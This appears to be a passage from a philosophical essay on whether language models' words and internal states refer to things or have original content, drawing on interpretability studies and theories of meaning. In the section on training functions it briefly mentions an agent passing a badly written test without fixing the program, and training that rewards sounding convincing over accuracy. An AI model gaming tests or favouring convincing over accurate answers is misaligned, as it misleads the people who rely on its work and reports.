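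Hattiangadi and Schoubye can correctly reply that an effect doesn't always represent its cause. Smoke, for example, doesn't refer to fire. But people already use the names on Klein's list for those camps.

### Do designers supply the reference?

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler agrees that a model's names can refer but denies that they do so by joining Kripke's chains. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. Each gets automated messages from Bank of America that begin "Message for SAMUEL". Each message is for only one of them, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either man. Wheeler says the general intentions of the bank's programmers and staff are enough to make the name refer.

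He thinks something similar is true of ChatGPT. Its designers meant it to produce true and relevant sentences, just as a thermostat's makers mean its display to show the temperature. On this view, the model's words are like the states of Dennett's vending machine, which get their meaning from what people want the machine to do.

Wheeler rejects Koch's account because training uses people's posts only as evidence of which words tend to follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it doesn't matter what the books mean. But a process can preserve meaning without responding to it. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a photocopier responds only to ink, yet its copies mean what the originals meant.

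The bank example also supports the chain account as much as Wheeler's. When Wheeler opened his bank account, he wrote "Samuel" on a form, meaning himself, and the bank's computer copied the name from the form. Stone and Stojnić add that a bank's program has a record to put into words, whereas no designer decided what "that" would refer to in a chatbot's reply. Designers' intentions may explain why a model writes English, but they are too general to explain what each word refers to.

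### Copies and new names

Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a language model is like a library, which only passes on what people have written, or like a librarian, who has beliefs and intentions. They first defend the comparison with a library. If the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, though nobody meant to make it. A program that picks single words at random from a library also copies meaningful words. But if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole is a meaningless accident.

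Unlike this program, modern models respond to how words fit together. Lederman and Mahowald call a sentence intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Whether a model produces intelligible text or gibberish depends on which it learned from. So a model's new sentences can get their meaning from the sentences it learned from.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model would have learned the same things from a language with the same patterns as English but different meanings. They conclude that it responds to patterns and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same copy of a page in either language, and they agree that photocopies have meaning. If the meaning comes from the history of the words, two identical models should write about different things when their training texts did, just as Oscar and his double do.

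New names are harder for the library view to explain, because if the model has no intentions, it is unclear whose intention makes a new name refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no earlier text had used it for him. A model can also draw a picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which didn't exist until it drew them.

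| Whose intention? | How it might work | A problem case |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated answers during training | Their ratings bring the model into line with human goals | Models without such ratings can probably coin names too |
| The designers | They intended the model's words to refer, as a thermometer's maker intends its readings to | Another team builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
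| The user | She intends the name to stand for whoever the text describes | A random process happens to produce the same request |
| The readers | They take the name to refer to Robespierre | They could also read a name in marks that the wind made in sand |

Lederman and Mahowald consider the last answer the most promising for the library view, but they suggest that the model itself may have the intention. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Suppose you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history. If you suppose that the model believes you, you can predict that it will describe Lu as teaching students and reading French. Predicting this from the model's billions of internal settings would be much harder. This doesn't make the model's beliefs depend on anyone's opinion, because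 people can be wrong about which explanations are good, as they could be about ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

If interpretationism is right, a model can name Robespierre the same way a person can, and may also mean something by what it writes. Cappelen and Dever later went further and described ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have intentions to communicate, because training rewards them for producing text that people prefer, not for conveying any particular message. Whether a model's internal states are about anything is a separate question that we can't settle from its words.

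Stone and Stojnić also deny that a new name needs the right intention. Suppose a friend plays the same game with the French politician Paul Barras in mind but gets the history wrong, so that her clues fit Robespierre. They say her text is still about Robespierre. I am not sure, since she could reasonably say she was talking about Barras and made mistakes. Another of their examples is more convincing. Someone draws a rooster and a frog, and means to name the rooster Fred and the frog Ted, but says, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker". Here the sentence itself assigns the names, and a model could write such a sentence too.

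Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the view that the invented names don't refer at all. This view wouldn't change their account of most other text, but they would have to accept that "Marion Starlight" only seems to refer to someone.

### Systems that see and act

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument about systems trained only on text. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two people on separate islands, without seeing the things they write about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye likewise say that models have no information about the things words refer to, because they train only on text. This isn't true of current systems that process images and sound, search the web and operate computers. The 2025 paper *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* traces how links between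 words and what they stand for can develop inside models, including models that work with images.

Most of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case doesn't depend on this assumption. Images also reach the network as numbers, so if numbers can't carry the right intentions, adding images won't supply them. But their argument about pronouns is weaker when a system can process images. If it receives a photograph of two dogs, draws a box around one and writes "this one is limping", it is hard to believe there is no fact about which dog "this one" refers to.

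Mandelkern and Linzen's argument needs no change, because they meant it to work even for a system with no senses. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) maintains that people still supply any connection between a model's words and the world, and that models can only weaken it by making things up. But other people also supplied Luke's connection with Peano. And a system can add to the connection, as when it runs a program and reports an error nobody had noticed.

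Acting also gives a system feedback. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that deletes a file and then can't open it, which tests its use of the words "file" and "delete". However, the feedback arrives mostly as more text, and it changes the network only if developers use the record for further training. According to the paper, there is no known test of whether acting changes what a network represents. Stone and Stojnić add that web searches and step-by-step reasoning don't make it easier to find an intention to communicate, because the same training guides which text the model produces.

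Acting does make the reference of some new names easier to explain. If a model creates a file called "draft_7" and later opens it by that name, the name stands for that file even if no person ever reads it, because the computer's file system connects the two. Nothing similar connects "Marion Starlight" with Robespierre. The connection between the name and the file is conventional, since engineers designed file systems to work this way, but none of them had this file in mind.

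## Could the internal states of an AI system have original content?

The file name "draft_7" refers to a file because of a convention that engineers built into the file system. No engineer set up a convention for the internal states that lead an AI agent to open that file. If those states are about anything, their content has to come from something other than such a convention.

A language model's weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it calculates from a particular input using those weights. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, look for activation patterns that correlate with something recognisable. Suppose they find a pattern that appears whenever a text concerns France, and they call it "the France feature".

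Researchers choose the name of a pattern in a model, and the model would work the same way if they called it "feature 4,017". But it is a fact about the model which inputs produce the pattern and how the output changes if someone suppresses it. Ma and Kanai's distinction between labels and causal organisation applies here too. A name such as "France" is also a hypothesis that can be wrong. The pattern might respond to anything written in French, or to the word "France" even in the name of the novelist Anatole France.

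### A network that adds by turning circles

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a neural network had learned to add modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, and it eventually added the rest correctly too. The network was tiny even by the standards of the time, which made it possible to analyse how it worked.

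Imagine a clock face with 113 marks, each about 3.186 degrees from the next. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. Together they make 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. The network does something equivalent with sines and cosines. It represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle and combines them according to a rule from school trigonometry:

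cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer scores 1, but with a single clock the answers on either side would score 0.998, which is almost as high. The network therefore uses five clocks whose hands move at different speeds, so that a wrong answer that scores high on one clock scores low on others.

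Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's activity. The network could no longer add when they removed the activity belonging to the five clocks, but it still could when they removed the activity at all the other speeds.

The network accepts only 12,769 input pairs, so anyone can check them all and rule out any function that differs from addition modulo 113 for even one pair. But this check doesn't determine what the symbols stand for. Suppose "1" stands for 2, "2" for 4 and so on, with every number doubled modulo 113. Then "100 + 50 = 37" means that 87 + 100 = 74, which is also true modulo 113. Multiplying by any other number from 1 to 112 works just as well, so 112 ways of reading the symbols make every answer correct.

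Like the full adder, the network adds under each of these labelings. "3" stands for three rather than six because the researchers used the ordinary numerals when they wrote the training data, not because of anything inside the network.

### Information that is present but idle

Larger models also seem to use repeating patterns of this kind. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) cites evidence that language models often represent numbers by patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. A pattern that repeats every 10 steps gives a number's last digit. The paper also cites a study that describes language models' arithmetic as a bag of heuristics rather than one general algorithm.

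Barman and colleagues looked for such patterns with a linear probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to a network's activations to see what they can predict from them. They first trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. They then applied the probe to the model's internal state just before its answer. The probe recovered the last digit of the first number 87 per cent of the time and that of the second 98 per cent, but it recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

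A second version of the model had extra training that rewarded it for encoding numerical information in its internal states, such as where a digit belongs and whether there is a carry. The probe then recovered the last digit of the sum 84.8 per cent of the time. But this version still failed at longer sums, getting 27 per cent right when the numbers had one or two more digits than in training and 0.1 per cent when they had three or four more.

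The extra training shaped the states to inform additional output units that play no part when the model writes an answer. A probe might therefore find information about the sum that contributes little to the answer. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make the general point that decoding information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

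Altering a network's internal states gives better evidence. Freire and colleagues describe a network that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Which moves are legal depends on where the discs are, but the network received only lists of moves. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, the network's behaviour changed too. The researchers still choose labels such as "black disc on this square", but the state's effect on the predicted moves doesn't depend on the label.

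### Does a trained network add or quadd?

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's sceptical argument to the evaluation of language models. Like your past sums, a model's training data are a finite record that fits many rules. If the model passes a test on new examples, the record gets longer but still fits many rules. Barman and colleagues therefore expect a model to do well on numbers about as long as those in its training data and to fail abruptly on longer ones.

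They found this pattern in several models. These are the percentages of sums that one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, got right after training on numbers with up to 20 digits:

| Version of the model | Up to 20 digits | 21 or 22 digits | 23 or 24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra numerical information | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Position markers that line up the digits in columns | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

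They also gave models a rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to write out every step. The accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 90 per cent for five-digit numbers to 39 per cent for 35-digit numbers. Even with five digits, only 24 of its 90 correct sums had correct working. All the models were open and had at most 70 billion parameters, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that tools might extend the range. An agent that can write and run a program doesn't have to add long numbers itself.

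These results are useful evidence about how networks extrapolate, but they don't answer Kripke's question. His sceptic asks what would make an answer wrong, without predicting that a learner will get answers wrong. She would have the same doubts about a model that added numbers of every testable length perfectly. She has them about people, who also learn from finitely many examples and can usually add longer numbers.

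Suppose the ordinary version of Qwen3-0.6B gives the wrong total for two 21-digit numbers. We could say that it is adding badly, or that it is correctly computing another function that mostly agrees with addition up to 20 digits. If its dispositions determine what it computes, the second description is right. To call the output an error, we need a standard that the model can fail to meet.

Barman and colleagues mention Kripke's own suggestion that a community supplies the standard by correcting its members. They object that other people continually hold a speaker to a rule, whereas a test only checks a model against a fixed list of answers. This difference is real but need not be permanent, since developers can use corrections in further training.

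Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, gives another answer, which is to specify the domain. Whether 1 + 1 = 0 is correct depends on which arithmetic we are doing, and Choi thinks the sceptic's ambiguities disappear once we have said which. That is true, but the sceptic wants to know what determines the domain. If an evaluator specifies it, the standard comes from the evaluator. If something about the model specifies it, we still need to know what.

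### Jobs that training can give a state

In functional theories, the standard comes from a state's function rather than from an evaluator. Natural selection gave the frog's signal its function, and perhaps training can do the same for a network's states.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give the best-known defence of this idea in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). A vector here is a list of numbers, such as the activations that stand for a word. They ask how vectors could be about things in the world without borrowing their meaning from the people who interpret them. They call such meaning "intrinsic" but say it can depend on surroundings, so it is original in the terms used here.

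Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation with what it is about, for example a state for "dog" with dogs. The other four connect that state with an image of a dog, with states for "pet" and "furry", with another speaker's use of the word, or with a database of facts about dogs. They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because images and database entries are also representations, and something must connect them with dogs. They make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other words.

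One argument concludes that neither a camera nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding. This is surprising, since the usual advice is to give the machine senses. A camera can causally connect a system with dogs, but the system must also use that connection in a way that can go wrong.

Two conditions for original content come from theories of content in animals. First, a state must carry information about something, and the system must use the state because it carries that information. Second, the state's history must give it the function of carrying that information, so that it misrepresents when it occurs in the wrong circumstances.

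An agent might meet both conditions through training. Suppose engineers train it to repair programs and reward it when the repaired program passes a set of tests. When a program fails because a file is missing, a certain internal state appears and leads the agent to create the file, and the program passes. Training strengthens the weights responsible, so the state comes to have this effect because it occurred when files were missing. Its function is now to indicate that a file is missing. If a misleading error message later produces the state when the file is there, the state misrepresents the situation, whether or not anyone ever looks at it.

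Training a network is more like how Dretske's pigeon learned than how the frog's ancestors evolved. Natural selection keeps some variants and eliminates others, while training repeatedly makes small changes to a single network. But in each case a state has its present influence because of what it indicated in the past, which is what matters for the theory.

The function that training gives a model's internal states depends on what the training rewards. A model trained to predict text is rewarded for matching what people write, whether or not it is true. If most writers repeat a popular mistake about history, the model predicts better by repeating it too. This kind of training most clearly gives states the function of tracking what people write. But sometimes the next words depend on a fact that the text doesn't state, such as the position on an Othello board. Coelho Mollo and Millière think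 that in limited domains like this, training on text alone can select states that are about the world. As with the frog, it is still unclear exactly what such a state is about, because the same state might be about the board or about a pattern in the list of moves.

Their other argument concerns training on human preferences. This training favours states that track the facts if raters check the facts and prefer accurate answers, but it favours states that track what sounds convincing if confident mistakes fool the raters. Rewarding success at a task ties the states more closely to the world, though an agent rewarded for passing a test can pass a badly written one without fixing the program. All three kinds of training can give states functions they can fail to perform, though often not the functions the trainers intended.

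The same theory gives a partial answer about adding. Training rewarded Qwen3-0.6B for correct totals, so when it gives a wrong total for two ten-digit numbers, it has failed to do what it was trained to do. For 21-digit numbers there is no history of reward, so the theory gives no basis for calling a wrong total a failure. People face the same problem with numbers too long for anyone to add, but for this model it begins at 21 digits.

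### Words without a mind behind them

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that language models have anything like mental content but thinks their words are meaningful. He argues that philosophers have been applying the wrong theories to the question of whether a model's words mean anything. They should use theories of what gives words their meaning, and a word can get its meaning from a language that existed before the speaker did.

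One theory Grindrod uses is Gareth Evans's account of names, in which some people introduce and maintain the use of a name while others only pick it up. Grindrod puts language models in the second group. An AI agent that names a file and then uses the name to find it may be a counterexample.

Freire and colleagues also summarise how Grindrod applies his other theory, Millikan's. On this theory, words have functions, and a word or sentence that performs its function by corresponding to some state of affairs has conditions for being true. Grindrod argues that a language model produces words by exploiting a correspondence between its internal states and the world, so its sentences have such conditions too. Freire and colleagues object that this leaves open whether the model exploits the correspondence intentionally, and so can't justify crediting it with mental properties.

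They are right, but Grindrod would agree, since he denies that models are sources of mental intentionality. Their objection applies to people who would use his argument to show that models have minds. It also leaves open a third possibility, that a model's states have the same kind of content as a frog's states, which does not require an intention to use it.

### Is the content borrowed from the designers?

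An AI system's designers choose what to reward based on what they want. Perhaps the system's states get their content from the designers' wishes, as the vending machine's states got theirs from its owners' wishes.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) develops this thought into a rival theory. On this view, a system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its training only rewarded it for predicting text. A part inside the chatbot has the function of doing whatever it does to help answer those questions, even if nobody knows about the part. Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because its minerals formed structures that the Romans knew nothing about. Forming those structures was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do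 what the Romans wanted.

The main argument for this theory is that it fits what interpretability researchers want to know. They usually ask why a model fails at the task people now use it for, and its training history may not matter to them. That is a good reason to talk about functions tied to current use, but it doesn't rule out a state having another function that it owes to training, just as Otto's notebook entries might have one meaning by convention and another because they guide him.

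The two theories disagree when a system is put to a new use. Suppose a museum takes a chatbot that answers questions about astronomy and uses it to play a medieval monk who thinks the sun goes round the earth. On the deployment theory, the content of some of the chatbot's states may change as soon as the museum starts using it, as the content of the vending machine's states did in Panama. On the historical theory, the chatbot's states keep their content until further training gives them a new function.

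On the historical theory, an AI system's content need not be borrowed just because designers chose the goal of its training. Sheepdogs are good at noticing stray sheep partly because farmers have spent centuries breeding dogs that could, but people don't conclude from this that a sheepdog sees the sheep only in a borrowed sense.

What designers want is also distinct from what their training rewards. If they want accuracy but accidentally reward confidence, a state acquires the function of tracking what sounds confident. The designers' wishes helped cause this, but they don't determine what the state is about. By contrast, what the vending machine's owners want from it does determine what counts as an error.

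Training on human ratings is a harder case, because a rater has to understand an answer to judge it, so the standard that shapes the model's states depends on what the rater thinks. If that makes the content of those states partly derived, then the thoughts that Burge's patient has about arthritis also have partly derived content, because it depends partly on how other people use the word. In both cases, the content doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the state afterwards.

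### Purposes of one's own

A supporter of the objection can reply that the sheepdog, unlike the AI system, has needs of its own. In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane argues that we perceive and think to achieve goals, even if the goal is only to pick out some feature of the world. If so, only things with goals have mental states. AI agents develop unexpected sub-goals, but Cochrane thinks these are meaningless apart from the aims that people give them, just as running past a defender would be meaningless if nobody were trying to score. Living things can generate goals because their mental activity grows out of keeping themselves alive.

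Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, agrees that the purposes of current AI agents come from outside, even when those agents pursue goals their designers didn't intend. But he doesn't think that only living things could ever have their own purposes, and he sees tiny hints that AI systems could move towards having them. In *Representation and Agency* (2026), he says engineers who want to build agents will have to give them ways to keep their representations consistent and their behaviour directed at a common purpose.

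Cochrane and Shea may be right about purposes, but it is less clear that content requires a purpose of one's own. An accountant's search for a missing receipt has a point only because her employer wants the books to balance, but she is still thinking about the receipt. Cochrane could say that she has her own reasons for keeping the job, but those explain why she looks, not why her thought is about a receipt. The frog needs food, and its need helps to explain why its signal has a function. If training can give a state a function without such a need, as the functional theory allows, Cochrane has to show that such a function isn't enough for content. He might reply that it isn't enough for *mental* content, but then the dispute is partly about which states to call mental.

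Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a similar conclusion about language models from a theory of moral responsibility:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Language models have neither.
4. So they aren't morally responsible for anything.

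For the third step, Keshet points out that models learn statistical regularities in text and then produce each word by sampling from a list of probabilities. A thermometer that gives the wrong temperature is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it, and he thinks the same is true of a model's outputs. He adds that systems with cameras or microphones still rely mostly on text, and that extra steps of reasoning are only more sampling.

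Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but a random last step doesn't show that the states before it lack content, and a model can instead pick the most probable word each time. He also says that models don't sample while they are learning. That is true when they learn to predict existing text, but in training on human ratings, people judge answers that the model has sampled.

He also requires that an intrinsic state mean something *to the system*, which is a stronger condition than independence from an interpreter. The frog's signal might have its content independently of any interpreter without meaning anything to the frog. So even if no language model is responsible for what it writes, a model's states could have original content.

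### Dropping the distinction

Choi rejects the contrast between original and derived intentionality for brains and machines alike. He starts with a measure of intelligence. If *N* is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and *C* is the length of its full description, its intelligence density is

log *N* / *C*.

A lookup table needs a new entry for each answer, so its density falls towards zero as it grows. An addition circuit needs more gates for longer numbers, but log *N* and *C* both grow in proportion to the number of digits, so its density stays about the same. An addition program has a fixed length however long the numbers are, so its density increases without limit. Choi says only the program *knows* addition, and he identifies intentionality with having a finite mechanism of this kind. He doesn't think it matters whether the mechanism is in silicon or in a brain.

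The measure captures a real difference between storing answers and working them out, and it doesn't treat brains as a special case, but it leaves out too much to be a theory of content. The network that adds modulo 113 has the same mechanism under all 112 readings of its symbols, and Sprevak's two identical machines share a mechanism although one plays chess and the other predicts the stock market. A mechanism can therefore explain why a system gets answers right without determining what the answers are about. Conversely, the frog's signal might be about food even if the frog can produce only a few responses. Choi fairly describes his view as a competing frame rather than a refutation of Searle.

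Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that machines can understand and that ordinary words like "thinking" apply to them. He separates the experience of being someone from what Ned Block called access consciousness, in which information is available to many parts of a mind at once. He thinks that thinking and understanding mostly require neither, and that current models can have whatever access consciousness is required. In his view, saying that a model thinks is no more of a mistake than saying that a forklift lifts, as long as the word doesn't suggest abilities the model lacks. He suspects that people in 1960 would have immediately said that a current model could think.

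Masley thinks people who say machines can't "really" think draw many conclusions from this. The most basic is that AI will always do badly at problems unlike any in its training, where it would have to reason its way to an answer. AI agents have already refuted that conclusion by solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But their success doesn't settle whether their states have original content, because Haugeland's "hollow shell" objection is compatible with any level of performance. If Masley is right that understanding doesn't need experience, one reason for denying content to machines disappears. Someone who thinks all aboutness comes from experience will say he means something else by "understanding".

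The theories give the following verdicts on an agent built on a language model that has learned from text, ratings and tasks, and that uses tools:

| Where content comes from | Do the agent's internal states have content? | Is it original? |
|---|---|---|
| Success in predicting behaviour by ascribing beliefs (Dennett) | Yes, where such predictions work well | No, but Dennett says the same of human beings |
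| What a state gained its influence by indicating (Millikan and Dretske, extended to AI by Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Yes, for states that training has given a job, though the content may be indefinite | Yes, unless any human contribution to the standard makes it derived |
| What people use the system for (*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*) | Yes, for states that help with the task | No |
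| A state's role in reasoning | Perhaps for "and" and similar concepts, but not for Paris | Yes, where the role is enough |
| A finite mechanism that gives correct answers without limit (Choi) | Yes, where the agent has one | Choi rejects the question |
| Conscious experience alone (Pitt, Mendelovici and Strawson) | Only if the agent is conscious | Yes, if it is |
| Goals of the system's own (Cochrane) | No mental content at present | Only if the agent comes to have such goals |
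| Language and shared social practices (Steiner) | Only if the agent takes part in the practices and doesn't just produce the words | Yes for the community, with the agent's share in dispute |
| Nothing more basic (Boghossian) | The theory provides no test | Unknown |
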